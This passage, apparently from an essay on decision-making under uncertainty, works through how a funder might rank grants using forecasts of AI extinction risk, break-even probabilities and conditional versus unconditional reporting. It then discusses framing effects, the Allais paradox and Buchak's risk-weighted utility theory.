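Most newer estimates are well above 2%, but they rarely measure extinction alone. The median of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey, twice the 2023 figure, covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. According to Portfolio, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. At the median of 10%, Grant B gains 1 point and Grant C gains at most 0.18 points.

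These numbers are open to doubt because only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to do so. The answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. But the funder doesn't need the survey to be accurate to within a few points, because the comparison would favour C only if the true figure were about a fifth of the median or less.

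The wording is a more serious problem. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all meaningful influence over the future but may survive and even prosper. They also note that an argument for extinction has to explain why widely scattered populations would fail to adapt. A researcher who answers 10% might therefore put the chance of extinction alone much lower.

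The funder's scale doesn't assign a value to a future in which humanity survives but is disempowered. If she values it at 0, like extinction, the whole 10% counts and B is much better. If she thinks it is as good as any other future in which humanity survives, only the extinction cases count, and B is better if they make up more than about a fifth of the 10%.

Some people estimate the chance of extinction itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. A summary above the article changes this to "this decade", which has little more than three years left. Both periods fall within the century, so B gains at least 1 point either way. But Hubinger is one person in a field that attracts people who worry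 about AI, so his estimate should count for less than a survey of similar quality.

Asking language models doesn't resolve the disagreement. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was also 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Every figure in that range favours B, but Kauk warns that the answers are not independent and probably echo published surveys. If the funder has already counted the AI Impacts survey, adding the models' answers would mostly count it again.

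The LEAP panel's forecasts from May and June 2026 are harder to use because they depend on a premise about how fast AI progresses and concern a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the risk of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly.

To turn these into forecasts of extinction, the funder has to guess what fraction of such catastrophes would kill everyone. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median for extinction from any cause was 30% of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' was 11% of theirs. These ratios are rough guides because they come from group medians and cover all hazards.

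| LEAP premise | AI catastrophe by 2100 | AI extinction, using 30% | AI extinction, using 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Rapid progress | 10% | 3% | 1.1% |

Only one of the four results is above the break-even risk of 2%. Grant B is better if AI progresses rapidly and at least a fifth of AI catastrophes end in extinction. If progress is slow, almost every catastrophe would have to end in extinction for B to be better.

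The pace of AI is therefore another shared premise that doesn't cancel between B and C, even if neither grant affects it. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and the funder used the experts' ratio of 30%. She should then choose B if she gives rapid progress more than about a 56% chance. If the research under B worked by persuading companies to slow down, she would need to use a different chance of rapid progress for each grant.

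Large risks also count for more than small ones when the funder combines forecasts. Choosing B instead of C loses 0.16 points if the superforecasters are right, while choosing C instead of B loses about 0.82 points if the AI risk is 10%. So even if she mostly trusts the superforecasters, she should choose B if she thinks the 10% figure has more than about a one-in-six chance of being right.

### Changing two assumptions

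The comparison so far assumes that Grant C has no effect on survival. But stronger international institutions might provoke a hostile government, or give a future dictator more to seize. Suppose the superforecasters are right and Grant C lowers the chance of survival by 0.05 percentage points. Its gain then falls from 0.20 to 0.15 points, which is still the largest gain of any grant. If it lowers the chance of survival by 0.15 points, its gain falls to 0.05 points and Grant D becomes the best choice.

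The choice switches from C to D when the side effect lowers the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points, or one future in a thousand. Earlier, the funder could rank these two grants without a forecast only because neither affected survival. An effect that small calls for an argument about causes, as with the three programmes. On the experts' figures, B was already ahead of C, so the side effect doesn't change her choice.

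The other assumption is that extinction is worth 0. If it is worth z instead, saving a future gains 1 − z. On the experts' figures, Grant B is then worth 0.30 × (1 − z) points, while C is still worth 0.19, so C is better if z is above about 0.37. The funder might set z that high if she thought another civilization would probably replace ours and do nearly as well.

The same calculation applies to the quality of the futures that B saves. A world that nearly loses control of AI might be badly run in other ways, which would make those futures less valuable. If extinction is worth 0 and each of those futures is worth less than 0.63, C is again better on the experts' figures.

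On the superforecasters' figures, B does not overtake C at any value of z between 0 and 1. It would do so only if z were below about −4.2, meaning that what followed extinction was more than four times as bad as a surviving future is good. A funder who trusts the superforecasters should therefore focus on checking C for side effects, and one who trusts the experts should think harder about the future that extinction would replace.

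### A checklist

The funder's work follows an order that suits most comparisons of this kind.

| Step | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the premise, the period and the outcome. | Two forecasters accept the wording but disagree about which futures it leaves out. |
| 2. List the options, including doing nothing, with what each costs and when. | The best option is worth less than its cost once the futures where the premise fails are counted. |
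| 3. Ask whether any option changes the chance that the premise holds. | An option scores zero on the very thing it is for, as Grant B does if humanity survives. |
| 4. Compare the options in the futures where the premise fails. | The ranking changes when the premise becomes less likely. |
| 5. Ask how much total risk would remain under each option. | The futures saved by removing each hazard alone add up to more than the total risk, although no hazard causes another. |
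| 6. If survival is at stake, value both extinction and the futures that each option saves. | An option looks worse only because it saves futures that are below average. |
| 7. Work out the break-even probability, then look for forecasts. | A forecast of disempowerment, or of 10% of people dying, appears in the calculation as a forecast of extinction. |
| 8. Report the results with and without the premise. | Readers can't tell whether they disagree about the premise or about the options. |

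Working out the break-even point before collecting forecasts saves effort. Learning whether the AI risk is 10% or 18% would not change the funder's decision, but a good reason to believe it is 1% rather than 3% would.

### Showing both results

The funder's own report could be short:

If humanity survives this century, Grant C adds 0.20 points, Grant D adds 0.10 and Grant B adds nothing. If we include the risk of extinction, C and D still add about 0.20 and 0.10, while B adds 0.04 using the superforecasters' forecasts and 0.30 using the experts'. B is better than C if the risk of extinction from AI is above about 2%. We assume that C does not make survival less likely and that extinction is worth 0.

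A reader who thinks the AI risk is 5% can see that she should prefer B. A reader who doubts that institutions improve the future at all can see that she disputes the 0.2%, and that no forecast of extinction will settle the matter. If they saw only the unconditional results, these readers might argue about AI when they disagree about institutions, and if they saw only the conditional results, neither would learn what B is for.

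Another reason to show both is that people may choose differently when they see the same odds with and without a premise. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky demonstrated this in 1979 with a two-stage game. The game has a 75% chance of ending at the first stage, in which case the player wins nothing. If it continues, she gets either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but she must choose between these before the game starts.

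The premise "if the game reaches the second stage" can be left out of this comparison because her choice doesn't affect whether the game continues, and both options pay nothing if it ends. Over the whole game, she is choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Yet about 78% of people took the 3,000 in the two-stage version, while about 65% took the chance of 4,000 when Kahneman and Tversky stated the overall odds in one step.

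UNSW's teaching page *Certainty and Pseudo-Certainty* attributes this to the appeal of certainty. The 3,000 looks certain in the two-stage version, although the player has only a one-in-four chance of getting it. Grant C has the same appeal, because its benefit is certain if humanity survives, while B only changes a probability. A report that gave only the conditional results might therefore make C look safer than it is.

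This effect is weaker in a broader group of people. Millroth, Nilsson and Juslin (2019), in *The decision paradoxes motivating Prospect Theory*, repeated Kahneman and Tversky's problems with about 1,800 people recruited online. The original participants were university students.

| | Took the 3,000 in the two-stage version | Took the chance of 4,000 in the one-stage version |
|---|---|---|
| Kahneman and Tversky | 78% | 65% |
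| Millroth and colleagues | 84% | 44% |

In the replication, the majority preferred the 3,000 in both versions. The wording still mattered, since the share who chose it fell from 84% to 56% when people saw the overall odds. But Millroth and colleagues clearly reproduced the majority pattern for only two of the nine paradoxes in the original study, and this wasn't one of them.

People who were better with numbers reproduced more of the paradoxes. In the two-stage game, the majority's choice reversed between versions only among the 37 people in the main study who answered all four numeracy questions correctly. People with lower scores more often took the option with the smaller chance of winning nothing, whichever version they saw. This is weak evidence about any particular group, but it gives a funder no reason to think that advisers who are good at arithmetic will avoid the paradoxes.

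People also sometimes fail to draw the conclusion that the sure-thing principle recommends. In 1992, Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students to imagine that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday. Many would buy it if they knew they had passed, and many would if they knew they had failed, but fewer would buy it before they knew the result. Tversky and Shafir called this the disjunction effect and also reported it for repeated gambles. Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Replication*, tested both problems again with 890 people and found the effect in only one.

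A committee choosing between C and D might postpone its decision until it knew whether the superforecasters or the experts were right. C is better in both cases, so waiting would achieve nothing. The report can prevent this delay by stating that the ranking of C and D doesn't depend on the forecasts, so that readers don't have to work it out from two columns of figures.

### Whether these reversals are mistakes

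The Allais paradox makes it harder to dismiss every such reversal as an error. The economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1953, and it is easiest to follow as a lottery with 100 tickets. You draw one at random, after choosing between a safe and a risky option. You face this choice twice, with different prizes:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
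| First choice, risky | $1 million | $0 | $5 million |
| Second choice, safe | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $0 | $5 million |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. But within each choice, the two options pay the same for tickets 1 to 89. If you assume you'll draw ticket 90 or higher, the two choices are identical. According to Savage's principle, you should therefore take either the safe option both times or the risky option both times.

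One defence of switching is that the table leaves out how people feel about the result. Someone who draws ticket 90 after turning down a certain million will feel much worse than someone who never expected to win. If that feeling counts, the two results of $0 aren't the same, and the person who switches hasn't broken the principle.

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a bolder defence in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argues that a rational person can care about features of a whole gamble that disappear when she considers each ticket separately, such as how bad the worst result is. In her theory, a person starts with the value of the worst result and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. If that chance is p, standard theory weights the improvement by p. A cautious person might weight it by p², which is smaller when p is between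 0 and 1.

Suppose she values $0 at 0, $1 million at 1, and $5 million at 2. In the first choice, the safe option is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.990, so she chooses the safe option. In the second, the safe option is worth 0.11² = 0.012 and the risky one is worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.020, so she chooses the risky option. Her consistent attitude to risk produces the pattern that Savage's principle forbids.

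Critics object that she won't stick to her plan. Suppose she takes the safe option in the first choice, then learns that her ticket is 90 or higher. The risky option now gives her a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 to her, so she would want to switch. If her ticket is 89 or lower, switching makes no difference. She therefore turns down an option she would be happy to have whatever she learned. Buchak accepts that such a person may sometimes have reason to avoid free information, but doesn't think this makes her irrational. A guaranteed million is a feature of the plan as a whole, and it no longer matters once she knows which tickets are left.

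Even if Buchak is right, her theory doesn't justify the reversal in Kahneman and Tversky's game. The two Allais choices are between different gambles, but the two-stage and one-stage games give the player the same chances of winning the same amounts, and the player commits to a choice before either begins. Buchak's theory ranks the options by those chances, so it ranks them the same way in both versions. Someone whose choice depends on the description has made a mistake by Buchak's standards as well as Savage's. The same is true in the holiday example, unless the uncertainty itself would spoil the holiday.

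Buchak's theory is a reason for the funder to report the unconditional results even when a premise cancels in the ordinary calculation. A cautious reader may care about how likely the worst result is, and a conditional comparison leaves that out. Grant C still beats Grant D for such a reader because it is at least as good in every future. But if she gives a chance of p a weight of p², a rise in the chance of survival counts about twice as much relative to a gain in value, and the AI risk at which Grant B overtakes Grant C falls from about 2% to about 1%.
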